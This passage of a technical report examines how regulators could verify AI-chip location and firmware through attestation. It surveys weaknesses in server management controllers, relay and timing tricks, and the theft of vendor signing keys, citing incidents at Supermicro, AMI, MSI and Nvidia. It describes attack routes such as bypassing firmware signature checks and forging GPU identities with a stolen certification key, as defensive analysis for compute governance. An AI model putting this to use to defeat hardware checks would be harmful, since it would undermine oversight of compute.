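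*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to cover what the machine did. It adds measurements of the datasets, the model and the output to the CPU's report, so a regulator could check, for example, which dataset a company used to fine-tune a model. On a prototype with Intel TDX and an H100, this added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The paper also models the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, and confirms its guarantees under assumptions that exclude probes on the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs. Those attacks are among the first a dishonest operator would try.

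Nesting shows which guest collected the GPU reports, but not that the GPUs were attached to that guest's server. To conclude that, the verifier still has to trust the approved image and assume that nobody has extracted the CPU's key.

Another remedy ties a report to an encrypted connection. The guest creates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the CPU's report. A verifier that opens a connection using that key is connected to the guest described in the report. The SPDM session between the guest and a GPU similarly ties the GPU's report to their connection.

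This helps customers more than it helps regulators. If an operator managed to forward the entire session to a GPU in another building, the job would run there under encryption. A customer who cared only about secrecy would just see a slower job, but a regulator trying to learn which GPUs are at site S would get the wrong answer.

Repeating a check periodically limits how long a pass remains useful. It also makes cheating more expensive, because a relay needs an honest machine ready for every check. If all the GPUs in the inventory have to answer at the same random moment, an operator can't use one honest server to cover for several others. But a relay that runs all the time will pass every check.

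| Remedy | What it ties together | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU reports inside the CPU's report | The GPU reports and the guest that collected them | Whether the GPUs are attached to that guest's server, and everything if the CPU's key leaks |
| Keys bound to reports | A report and the far end of an encrypted connection | Where the far end is, and whether somebody steals the key later |
| Repeated checks | The state of the machine at successive moments | What happens between checks, and a permanent relay |

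The verifier can also keep a record. In Schambach and colleagues' system, the guest submits the CPU's and GPUs' reports together to a separate service. The service marks them as attested and only then issues a signing key. This prevents anyone from running a second copy of the same virtual machine unnoticed, but the service still relies on the guest to report which GPUs it has.

### Two systems from 2026

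*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for Kubernetes clusters whose machines run as confidential virtual machines. A central verifier, itself in a confidential virtual machine, sends each new machine a random number. It then checks the vendor's certificate chain, the signature, the launch measurement, the firmware version and the returned number. On machines with GPUs, the combined report also includes the GPU's evidence.

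If every check passes, the verifier issues a certificate for a key that the machine created in protected memory and whose hash is in the report. Other machines in the cluster refuse connections from anything without such a certificate.

The certificates last hours, and a machine must pass the whole check again to renew one, so the design needs no separate list of revoked certificates. If the minimum firmware version goes up, machines that haven't updated can't get new certificates once the old ones expire.

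Outside customers need fresher evidence, but a CPU can sign only a limited number of reports, so making a new one for every connection is impractical. Instead, the verifier signs the current time, and the machine includes that signature in its next report. A customer can then check that the report is recent, typically no more than a few minutes old.

None of these checks shows which machine replied, because any genuine machine running an approved image would pass. That is sensible for protecting customers' data but leaves the site S claim unproven. Asad and colleagues also trust whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically, and cite TEE.fail and Battering RAM as reasons they have to. The cluster's operator signs the list of approved software, but under a rule on AI chips, the regulator would have to take over that list.

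Targon, a network run by the company Manifold Labs, uses servers contributed by anonymous owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a paper by Manifold Labs and Intel, assumes that these owners have full physical control of the machines. Each owner downloads an encrypted virtual machine, and a key service releases the decryption key only if the CPU's report shows the expected startup software.

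A participant called a validator sends each machine a new random number about every 72 minutes. The machine gathers an Nvidia attestation of its GPUs, adds details such as GPU specifications, and nests both in the CPU's report. The validators are untrusted relays, so the key service judges the evidence. It sends the report to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verifier, and then checks the measurements and the GPU evidence itself. A machine that fails any check goes offline immediately and gets no more work.

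Targon also ties each virtual machine to an internet address. The key service records the address at the first successful check and rejects later requests from any other address, even if the owner's address changes for an innocent reason. This makes it harder to move a copy of the virtual machine elsewhere. But an address identifies a network connection, which several servers can share, and an owner could route a distant machine's traffic through that connection.

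The weak point is the CPU's signature. The paper assumes that nobody can forge attestation signatures, even with full control of the hardware, but it recommends 5th and 6th generation Xeon processors, and TEE.fail affects both. An owner with an extracted key could therefore repeat the dstack trick and pass attestation every 72 minutes.

Because the challenges also come at regular intervals, an owner who knows when the next one is due has over an hour to use the GPUs for something else. Targon's owners lose income if they do that because the network pays for capacity. A rule on AI chips would usually offer no such reward, so a regulator would have to issue challenges at random times.

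### When the vendor runs the verifier

In Targon's case, Intel made the CPU, certified its key and judged its report. RFC 9334 allows one organization to hold several roles, and for GPUs Nvidia can be the endorser, reference value provider and verifier. A mistake in its reference values could go unnoticed in all three roles, and a government with power over the company could get a false pass without touching a chip.

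A regulator that judged the evidence on its own computers would be safe from a false verdict by Nvidia's service, but wrong reference values could still mislead it.

Another option is to make the verifier attest to its own software, as in C8s. Somebody then has to judge the verifier's evidence. In C8s the cluster's operator does this once, by hand, when installing it. Everything later depends on that check, so at site S the regulator would have to do it.

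The Trusted Computing Group sees value in keeping the vendor and the cloud company separate, because an attack would then require them to collude. This protection is weakening as cloud companies make more of their own chips. If one company designs the chip, certifies it, approves the firmware and owns the building, the signed evidence is only as trustworthy as that company.

Relying on a service also requires a rule for when the service is down. In C8s, existing certificates keep working until they expire, but no new machine can join. If a regulator treated "no answer from the verifier" as a pass, an operator could pass by cutting the connection. If it treated every outage as a failure, an outage at Intel or Nvidia could stop thousands of lawful machines. To tell an outage from a deliberate disconnection, the regulator could check whether other sites can still reach the service, and give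 a short grace period only when they can't.

Operators have good reason to worry about sharing reports, which reveal firmware versions and the layout of the server. An attacker who learns that a machine runs a vulnerable version knows what to attack. Sun and colleagues recommend giving the relying party only the result it needs and restricting the full package to authorized verifiers.

### When results conflict

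If Nvidia's service passes all eight GPUs but the host's measurement doesn't match any approved image, the verifier can keep the GPU reports. It should discard everything that depends on the host, including the host's list of attached GPUs and any nesting the host did.

A verifier should not judge evidence by counting how many reports agree. The host's inventory, driver version and estimate of its location all have the same source, so a compromised host can falsify all three and make them agree.

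Two verifiers can also disagree about the same evidence, perhaps because one has newer reference values, so step 8 keeps the original reports as well as the verdict. A host that passed in July 2026 might have failed after AMD's August advisory on firmware rollback, and a regulator could check this from the stored report without asking the operator for anything.

Conflicts between independent sources matter most. If an inspector's record lists a GPU that never responds to challenges, and an unlisted GPU responds in its place, then either the record is wrong or somebody has moved a module. More challenges over the network can't settle which, so somebody has to open the case and read the serial number.

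## What can the server's management controller do beneath the chip?

An operator can change what runs in a server without opening the case. Technicians do much of that work remotely through the baseboard management controller (BMC), which sits beneath the host in the tree of assumptions for site S. Even a GPU with sound firmware and a safe key can't defend against some BMC actions, such as cutting the GPU's power.

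### A second computer on the board

In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, HD Moore describes the baseboard management controller (BMC) as a separate machine. Moore co-founded the security company runZero and has studied these devices since 2013. The BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts, and usually its own copy of Linux. It runs on standby power, so it starts when somebody plugs the server in, before any host firmware has run. It keeps running after the host shuts down and stops only when somebody unplugs the server.

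Some boards give the BMC its own network port. On others it shares the host's port, so it sits behind firewall rules written for the server. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports Moore's explanation that BMCs end up on the public internet by accident when a setting resets and the BMC requests an address on whatever network the shared port is connected to.

The BMC's firmware is on a separate flash chip, so reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks doesn't affect it. In 2021 researchers found iLOBleed, malware in the controllers of HPE servers. Moore notes that when an administrator updated the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the update and stayed in place. The version number a BMC reports is therefore weak evidence of which firmware it is running.

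### Powers over the running server

Most of these powers are ordinary product features. For the claim about site S, they matter in different places:

| What the BMC can do | Part of the claim at risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the server on or off, or reset it | "run approved firmware" | The operator can answer a check and then restart the GPUs with something else |
| Supply keyboard input and a startup disk | "these eight" | The host can start software that lists its GPUs falsely |
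| Change the host's firmware or its settings | "these eight" | The change takes effect before the operating system loads |
| Read or write host memory, on some models | "these eight", and evidence about the server's workload | Somebody could alter the host's software while it runs |
| Exchange messages with the GPUs over a management bus | "run approved firmware", and readings of use | The BMC can sit between the GPUs and whoever updates or monitors them |

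The baseboard management controller (BMC) doesn't undermine the claim that a GPU is genuine, because the GPU's private key never passes through it. It can undermine the claim that the GPU is at site S only when the location evidence comes from the server's own readings or inventory instead of a signed reply from the GPU.

Nvidia's security researchers tested several of these powers in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, a study of BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. They found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. Once in control of the BMC, they used its remote console to change the host's startup options and get a command line on the host without a host password. They also used the BMC to write to the flash chip that stores the host's firmware settings, and confirmed that this could turn off the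 host's secure boot. Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX H100 server also relies on a BMC.

How easily a management controller can access the host's memory depends on its model. HPE's iLO 4 controllers can read and write it without any software on the host, and Moore says the host's operating system can't see this happening. It is harder with ASPEED's management controller chips, which Supermicro and others use, and the host's own memory protection can block it. A confidential virtual machine should be safer than an ordinary host, because the CPU keeps devices out of the virtual machine's private memory.

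The management bus is a slow connection inside the server that joins the BMC to network cards, power supplies and the board that holds the GPUs. The BMC requests a description from each component and processes the reply. According to Moore, this path requires no authentication beyond a connection to the bus. A counterfeit card, or a genuine network card with corrupted firmware, could therefore attack the BMC from inside the case.

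The host can attack the BMC too. On servers with the usual internal channel between them, anyone with administrator rights on the host can create BMC accounts or reinstall BMC firmware without a BMC password. Because each can compromise the other, a regulator can't rely on either to verify the other. Something that neither can alter has to check at least one of them.

### What a GPU can withstand

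The H100 should check firmware signatures the same way whether the firmware arrives from the driver or over the management bus. The server's management controller (BMC) can't sign a report in the GPU's name, so at worst it should be able to block or delay a genuine one. These expectations follow from the design and still need testing. Gu and colleagues probed the H100's registers over PCIe, so their results don't cover the management bus.

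Signatures don't stop an operator from turning the server off through the BMC. If the operator does this before an expected request, the regulator gets no report, which looks like an ordinary fault. Remote power control also makes it easy to swap firmware between checks, because nobody has to enter the building. A BMC that can deliver firmware could install an old signed version, if the GPU's fuses still allow it.

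The BMC might also be able to cause the voltage dips that make a chip skip an instruction. Moore catalogued BMC commands from 19 vendors, and 17 of those vendors had a general-purpose command that can reach power supplies and power-management chips. This shows that a path to the power hardware exists, but not that anybody can time a fault precisely enough to defeat a GPU's signature check.

Telemetry is the easiest target for a corrupted BMC. BMCs collect temperatures, fan speeds and power draw, which are useful to a regulator because a chip that is training a model draws a lot of power. If the GPU doesn't sign its readings, a corrupted BMC can change them before passing them on, and report 100 watts for a GPU that is drawing 700. If the GPU signed them, the BMC could only withhold them. A regulator could also compare the total reported power with an electricity meter outside the server,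 if it trusts the meter.

### Moore's measurements

For the 2026 study, Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, took them apart, and tested suspected flaws in emulators and on nine physical servers. Language models helped with the work, processing 38 billion tokens (small units of text) in about a month, only 6% of them to develop exploits. The study produced 123 confirmed findings, and Moore rated 23 of them critical or high.

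Moore then scanned the internet for BMCs and similar devices and compared the 126,151 hosts that responded with an inventory of 130,448 devices on corporate networks. The percentages below for internet hosts use a slightly smaller total of 125,430.

| Share of devices | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exploit without credentials, through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
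| The same, with the new findings included | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gives strangers a value for guessing a password offline | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The last row concerns IPMI, a widely used protocol for managing servers. Its specification requires a BMC to send a value computed from the account's password before the caller has authenticated. The caller can then test password guesses against that value on another computer, where no lockout applies. Researchers published this weakness in 2013, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* dates from the same year. A firmware update can't remove the weakness without departing from the specification.

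The size of the jump depends on what counted as exploitable before the new findings. In a second *Lights Out* talk a few days later, Moore also counted default and weak passwords. By that count, the exploitable share rose from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies. The internet share therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6, compared with more than 11 in the first version.

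Another 22% of the internet hosts were decoys set up to attract and study attackers. Moore didn't test them but kept them in the total. Without them, the public rate would be roughly 29%, almost the same as the corporate one. The corporate figures come from runZero's customers, who may not be typical, and the counts also vary with the method. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* gives more than 86,000 exposed BMCs for the same research, while Moore's slides give between 82,000 and 84,000. A speaker on a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium pointed out that scanning only one management interface finds fewer BMCs than scanning several.

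Most of the 123 findings require a login first, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' products, do not. Controlling a BMC does not in itself give control of a running host. Moore describes altering the BMC's firmware as tough and reaching the host as tougher still. Running code on the host was easy from HPE's controllers, but Moore called direct memory access only "very close" for Supermicro boards with ASPEED chips. Starting the host from a disk that the BMC supplies is much easier because it is a standard feature, but it interrupts whatever the server is doing.

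Moore doesn't count AI servers separately, but Kerner reports that some of the affected devices contain a million dollars of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password.

All these rates measure exposure to outside attackers. An honest operator should worry about such attackers, because they could steal a model or shut down thousands of GPUs just before a check. But the operator of site S already has the administrator password, so it can exploit flaws that require a login. A regulator therefore needs to know whether an administrator can make the BMC run firmware that its vendor never approved.

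### Two vendors' repairs

The best-known recent flaw was in AMI's MegaRAC, a BMC firmware package that many server makers use. An attacker could get past the login by falsifying one header in a web request. The flaw was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Goodin (2025), in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, reported in June 2025 that, according to CISA, hackers were using it. Moore notes that it was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* shows that AMI had disclosed another MegaRAC login bypass in 2023, also through a falsified header.

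Supermicro's flaw bears more directly on site S because it was in the check on new BMC firmware. The check hashed the signed regions of an uploaded file and verified the vendor's signature on that hash, but it took the list of signed regions from the same file. An attacker could put an untouched copy of the genuine firmware elsewhere in the file, point the list at that copy, and have the BMC run altered code. Nvidia's researchers found the first version of this flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025.

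In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) of the firmware security company Binarly showed in September that the fix could be bypassed, and that a similar flaw existed on other Supermicro boards. The test on one of those boards also defeated its BMC root of trust. That feature checked only the bootloader, the first program to run at startup, and not the operating system's kernel, so an altered kernel still ran. Supermicro listed about 100 affected models for that flaw alone and knew of no attacks. Binarly's founder said the affected fleets include AI data centers, according to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* (Goodin, 2025).

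Supermicro issued new fixes, and Binarly got past those too. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined a third round of patches, released in January 2026, and concluded that they fix the vulnerability and block a return to older versions. But Supermicro still signs with the same keys, and on one board the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where somebody with full control of the BMC could bypass it.

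Supermicro gave the two flaws disclosed in September a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which is lower than it would otherwise be because an attacker needs administrator rights. That reduction makes sense for a company worried about intruders, but a regulator should ignore it because a server's operator already has those rights. For a year or more, an operator could have installed its own BMC firmware on the affected boards through the normal update process.

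### Guarding the controller

The most useful defense here is a separate root-of-trust chip, like those that guard BMC and CPU firmware in Nvidia's designs. It can break the circular trust between the host and the BMC because neither can forge its reports. A regulator should ask how much of the firmware the chip covers, because Supermicro's root of trust stopped at the bootloader.

Even a complete firmware check can miss a program planted through the BMC's settings. Moore found that, on about four generations of one vendor's servers, an administrator could plant a program that runs at every startup by restoring a settings archive, which carries no signature. This involves no firmware update, and resetting the BMC doesn't remove the program. A report covering only the firmware could therefore contain all the right hashes while the BMC runs the operator's code. To close this gap, the measurement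 would have to include the settings, or the BMC would have to refuse unsigned archives.

Authentication on the management bus would address counterfeit and corrupted components. A BMC could send every device the SPDM requests that GPUs already answer, and ignore any device that fails. Moore's account suggests that BMCs commonly don't do this. The GPUs' ability to sign responses doesn't make the bus safer unless the BMC requests them.

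The verifier should add the BMC to its inventory and appraise a report from the BMC's root of trust along with the GPUs' reports. If a server has no root-of-trust chip for its BMC, the verifier should discount everything that reached it through the BMC, including power readings and the server's list of hardware. The GPUs' signed reports would still count.

The standard advice is to isolate the management network. Moore recommends turning IPMI off where possible, closing the internal channel that lets the host administer the BMC, and giving each BMC its own network segment. runZero and Nvidia also advise keeping BMCs off the public internet. These measures are worth taking, but the operator runs the management network at site S, so isolation protects the operator and its customers from intruders without restricting the operator. Closing the internal channel would also stop someone who controls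 only the host, such as a tenant, from corrupting the BMC.

OpenBMC, a free BMC firmware project, is spreading, though its adoption on AI servers is uneven. Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and the largest cloud companies already use it, and Moore expects it to become the norm. Outsiders can inspect its code, which should help a regulator, but a flaw in it can affect many vendors at once. TechSpot lists Nvidia's OpenBMC-derived systems among those affected by the login flaws Moore describes.

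Repairs have been slow. An independent researcher's disclosure, binreaper (2026), describes four flaws in OpenBMC's web server. The project learned of them on February 23, 2026, and the most severe was still unpatched in late May. In September, runZero disclosed further flaws that let an attacker bypass OpenBMC's login and gain privileges (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*). On November 4, Moore (2026) wrote that many of the study's issues still had no patch in OpenBMC and its derivatives, and that HPE controllers of the iLO 4 generation and older will remain exploitable permanently.

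Companies that rent out GPUs may be further behind on infrastructure security than the large clouds. In the 2025 conference talk *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, Demirkapi argues that the rise of GPU-focused providers has created a new class of infrastructure security problems, and contrasts these providers with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This matters for Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location tool for neoclouds abroad. If any of the server telemetry it uses passes through a BMC, the operator's administrators can reach that telemetry.

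## What happens to every layer when a vendor's signing key is stolen?

Someone who steals a vendor's signing key doesn't have to touch a server, because every chip or verifier that trusts the key accepts whatever the thief signs. Secure boot and attestation keep working as designed, and an inspector who opens the case at site S finds ordinary hardware. An operator who attacks memory with an interposer, by contrast, has to open every server whose reports it wants to forge.

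### Five kinds of key

The damage depends on what the vendor used the key for.

| Kind of key | What a thief could do with it | What it reaches | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | Make chips start altered firmware as if it were the vendor's | Every chip that trusts the key, perhaps a whole product generation | A verifier that sees an unknown measurement; nobody, if the chip sends no reports |
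| Driver signing | Make operating systems load a malicious driver | Every computer whose operating system trusts the certificate, even without the vendor's hardware | Malware researchers who come across a copy |
| Device certification | Make verifiers accept invented devices as genuine chips | Any number of invented devices, with no effect on real ones | Whoever compares the devices with the vendor's production records |
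| License issuing | Make chips accept licenses that no regulator approved | Every chip that enforces licenses under that key | A regulator that compares the work chips report with the licenses it issued |
| Verification service | Make agencies and customers accept a "pass" that the service never gave | Everyone who relies on the service | Whoever checks results against the service's own records |

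The license key is hypothetical for now, because it belongs to proposals like the CNAS design.

A thief with the firmware signing key can get altered firmware past secure boot. A verifier may still catch it, because its hash won't match any reference value, but only if the chip sends reports. To avoid detection, the thief would also have to forge Nvidia's signed files of reference values, or write early firmware that misreports what loads after it.

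Theft of the device certification key would do the most damage to the claim about site S. Nvidia's provisioner key signs the identity certificates of individual GPUs, so a thief could use it to certify keys generated on a laptop. Software holding those keys could pose as eight H100s and report measurements that match approved firmware. If it ran near the regulator's timing server, it could also produce false evidence that the GPUs were in a permitted country. "Genuine", "run approved firmware" and the timing evidence for "stand at site S" would all fail, although nobody had tampered with a GPU. A key extracted from one CPU, by contrast, would let a thief impersonate only one machine.

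If a thief invented GPUs with new identifiers, the verifier would find that they weren't in its inventory. A careful thief would copy the identifiers of real GPUs, but couldn't copy their private keys, so the public keys in the forged certificates would be different. A registry should therefore record each GPU's public key as well as its serial number.

The driver key matters least at site S, since the operator can already run any driver on its own host, though an intruder would have more use for the key.

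Recovery depends on who checks the signatures. A regulator can stop trusting a stolen certification key by changing a setting on its own computers, though Nvidia would then have to issue new certificates for every genuine GPU the key had certified. Firmware and license signatures are harder to deal with because chips in the operator's building check them.

### Keys that got out

Nvidia lost control of two driver-signing certificates in 2022. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken a terabyte of the company's data, and that the 20 gigabytes it published included the certificates. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that a few hours after one researcher drew attention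 to them, another posted links to malware signed as if it were Nvidia's.

Windows normally rejects drivers signed with expired certificates, but it made an exception for old certificates. According to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, Windows requires a trusted timestamp showing that the signature predates the expiry only for certificates issued after July 29, 2015. Revocation later closed some of the gap, but Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* explains that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone notices and reports malware signed with it. These articles mention no key that GPUs use to check firmware.

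The effects of the leak at MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, have lasted longer because the leak involved a key tied to fuses, which can't be reset. Intel's Boot Guard feature makes a computer check its manufacturer's signature on the boot firmware. The manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset, a companion chip to the CPU, and Intel's code uses that hash to decide whose signature to accept.

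In March 2023 the Money Message gang attacked MSI, claimed to have stolen 1.5 terabytes of data, including source code and private keys, and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. It later began publishing the files. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted firmware signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166, up from an early count of 116. Anyone who downloaded the keys could sign altered boot firmware that the affected machines would accept as MSI's own. Binarly also searched the firmware on MSI's website for code planted by the attackers and found none.

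Matrosov and Pagani explain in their 2025 talk, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, that computers are still vulnerable to a key leak from years ago because nobody can change the hash in the fuses. Binarly wrote that revoking such a key can take years or may be "impossible by design".

Leaked keys also turn up in products from companies that had no breach. Boot Guard keys that leaked from a Lenovo manufacturing partner in 2022 also protected some Intel and Supermicro devices. Binarly suspected that Intel generates keys on manufacturers' behalf, but Intel had told BleepingComputer that the system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these aren't Intel's signing keys. Either way, a buyer can't judge its exposure by asking whether its own supplier has had a breach.

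Signing keys can also leak without a break-in. In March 2025 a researcher alerted Binarly that Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, had apparently left Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package.

### Keys marked "do not trust"

Binarly disclosed the PKfail problem in July 2024. It concerns Secure Boot on PCs and servers, in which the host's firmware checks the software that starts the operating system. The Platform Key is at the top of Secure Boot's key hierarchy. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8105*, whoever holds its private half can change the lists of allowed and forbidden software.

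AMI, which develops the MegaRAC management firmware, generated test Platform Keys labeled "DO NOT TRUST", which manufacturers were supposed to replace. Hundreds of products shipped with them anyway. Matrosov and Pagani traced one test key's private half to source code that was public on GitHub from January to June 2023.

They also scanned 80,000 firmware images from major vendors and found 22 different non-production keys, which appeared in 10% of the images. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, according to CyberInsider's *PKfail untrusted keys expose major vulnerability in UEFI Secure Boot*. So for 12 years, companies shipped keys whose names included warnings against using them. Publicity seems to have reduced the problem, because by October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware from that year.

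PKfail is easier to repair than the MSI leak because software can replace a Platform Key. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, points users to a tool that does this. PKfail also gives the operator of site S little that it doesn't already have, because a server's owner can usually install its own Platform Key or switch Secure Boot off.

A similar label appears in Supermicro's management controllers (BMCs), where it matters more. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* describes a key called "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST" in the root of trust of one server board, and the same key in the firmware of 25 other series. The startup code tries several keys in turn and continues if any of them matches, so the test key is a risk even when there is a sound production key beside it. One private key also signs two successive stages of startup, so anyone who obtained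 it could sign code for both.

Nobody has found the private half of this test key in circulation, and Matrosov and Pagani say it did not leak. Binarly reported the key in June 2024, but Supermicro declined to treat it as a vulnerability, saying that other checks protect the firmware. That defense became weaker in 2025, when Ivanov demonstrated update flaws that bypassed the root of trust.

Supermicro reuses its production keys across products, so "any leak of the signing key will impact the entire ecosystem", Binarly founder Alex Matrosov told The Hacker News (2025). He recommended using different keys for each product line. There is no evidence that the keys have been stolen.

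### A leaked key or a broken check

MSI's leak and Supermicro's update flaws both let an attacker run altered firmware on a board that should reject it, but they need different repairs.

Supermicro's private key stayed secret, and the fault was in how the BMC chose the data to check. Corrected code fixes that, as long as the board also blocks downgrades to the faulty version. Ivanov found one board that accepted a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, both with valid signatures. At MSI the check worked correctly, so changing the code would not help. The board would have to stop trusting the stolen key.

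A flaw in AMD's CPUs made it possible to forge updates to microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor, without stealing the private key AMD signs them with. Part of the check on those updates uses a second key stored in the CPU, and Google researchers discovered that AMD had taken it from a worked example in a US government standard. AMD reused this key from its first Zen generation until at least the fourth. Knowing it was enough to craft updates that the CPUs accepted. According to Matrosov and Pagani, such an update can replace any CPU instruction. In the Google researchers' example, the random number generator always returned 4.

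A regulator that hears "we have patched it" should ask what went wrong. If the signature check was flawed, the regulator needs a minimum version number, and if the signing key leaked, it needs proof that each chip has stopped accepting the old key.

### The claims against Nvidia in late 2026

Two extortion groups said in late 2026 that they had Nvidia data. As of early December, neither had shown a signing key, and nobody had independently confirmed that either group broke into Nvidia.

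The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, listed Nvidia on its leak site on November 18, with a countdown ending on November 28. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) found no sample files or screenshots in the listing. It quoted a researcher who said the group had exaggerated earlier claims, named the wrong victims and reused stolen data. Nvidia told reporters it had "found no indication that NVIDIA systems or networks were affected" and was investigating an incident that may have affected a partner (Ferris, 2026, *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim*). Neither the researcher's statement nor Nvidia's rules out a theft of Nvidia's files from another company.

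Another group, INC Ransom, made a more detailed claim on December 3. It said it had about 650 gigabytes of Nvidia files on projects from 2019 to 2026 and would publish them in 21 days. EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) reports that the group posted 25 images labeled as internal Nvidia records, that nobody had independently verified the material, and that Nvidia hadn't specifically addressed this claim.

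The alleged files include drivers, as well as firmware and debugging material for the BMC and the host's boot firmware. The detailed list in *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) doesn't include signing keys. A Cybernews researcher who examined the samples said they showed data center configurations and component comparisons, and mentioned Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier. That fits a breach at a supplier but doesn't prove one.

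The absence of keys from the list is mildly reassuring, because a group trying to extort money has a strong reason to advertise its most valuable items, and Money Message did mention private keys in 2023. It isn't conclusive, because a gang may not know what is in 650 gigabytes of files. If the files are real, the more likely harm is that debugging material would help people find flaws. Firmware signatures remain secure even when the firmware is public, but Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the H100's startup from intercepted messages, and internal documents would have saved them that effort.

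A regulator investigating such a claim has to ask Nvidia how it stores each key and whether the partner under investigation had access to any of them. Querying GPUs can't settle the claim, because a GPU's reports look the same whether or not somebody has copied Nvidia's keys.

### Looking after the keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs files on request but never releases the key. Matrosov and Pagani call on firmware makers to use these modules, after finding private keys stored unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords. An intruder who controls the computer that submits files for signing could still get malicious firmware signed, but only until the company shuts them out, and the module's records could show which files to distrust. Someone with a copy of the key can keep signing for years without leaving a record.

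Splitting the key among several parties makes theft harder. Suppose three custodians each hold a share, any two can sign together, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its share to a thief. If the losses are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares in a year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If all three use the same model of security module and somebody finds a flaw in it, the losses aren't independent, and the chance could be close to 1% again.

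A vendor can split its signing key into shares held by different custodians. The shares can jointly produce an ordinary signature, so this method could work with chips already in use. Requiring a separate second signature, perhaps from a regulator, would work only on chips whose startup code checks for it. Neither arrangement helps if a thief copied the key before the vendor split it. The custodians could also all approve a file that a corrupted compiler had already altered.

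A public log helps even after a thief has the key. The vendor records the hash of every firmware file and certificate it signs in a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite, and verifiers reject anything that isn't on it. If the thief leaves a forgery out of the log, verifiers reject it. If the thief adds it, the vendor can see an entry it didn't make. This only works if someone checks the log. Competitors could also use a log of device certificates to count the chips a vendor makes, which Nvidia might object to.

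Logs work better for verifiers than for chips. A GPU checking firmware at startup usually has no connection to a log, and the operator could give it an outdated copy. The log would therefore help against invented GPUs and forged reference values, but it wouldn't stop a GPU at site S from starting firmware signed with the stolen key.

Matrosov advised Supermicro to use a separate key for each product, which limits how many machines one leaked key can affect. This helps less if the vendor stores the keys in the same place. MSI lost firmware keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166 in a single breach.

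### Revoking a key on a chip that stays offline

A revocation works only if someone delivers it to the devices that need it, and delivery can fail even when the owners cooperate. In July 2024 Microsoft published an update blocking some startup modules that could bypass Secure Boot, but the industry's shared revocation list omitted them. Matrosov and Pagani found that devices relying on the shared list remained exposed to a publicly known bypass for about six months.

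At site S, the operator decides whether notice of a revoked key arrives. A GPU on an isolated network checks firmware against whatever its fuses contain, and nothing inside it changes when Nvidia stops trusting a key. Expiry dates don't solve this, because a chip without its own protected clock gets the time from the host, and the operator can set the host's clock back. Hardware makers also don't always respect expiry dates. In Binarly's collection of firmware, 68% of the certificates for an Intel component that checks privileged firmware code had expired.

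Rollback fuses, which block old firmware versions, are less useful against a stolen signing key because the thief can give altered firmware a high version number and sign it. The chip needs a way to retire the key itself. For example, it can store hashes of several public keys at manufacture and burn a fuse to cancel one of them. The number of spare keys is limited, and someone still has to install the update that burns the fuse.

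The operator can also install firmware signed with the stolen key before the update cancelling that key arrives. The firmware can then ignore the update and show the version number the regulator expects. A signed report may expose the firmware if the first measurement comes from circuits it can't change.

Offline licensing makes a chip stop by default when its allowance runs out, so isolating the chip hurts the operator instead of helping. But if the license check runs in firmware, a thief with the firmware key can remove it. The check would have to be in fixed circuits with a separate key, and theft of that key would bring back the problem of getting a cancellation to an isolated chip.

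A broken signature algorithm would be worse than a stolen key, because an attacker could forge signatures for every vendor that uses the algorithm. The usual worry is that quantum computers will break current algorithms. Matrosov and Pagani expect that updating every firmware component to quantum-resistant algorithms will take years, and a chip whose permanent startup code can check only the older kind of signature can't switch at all.

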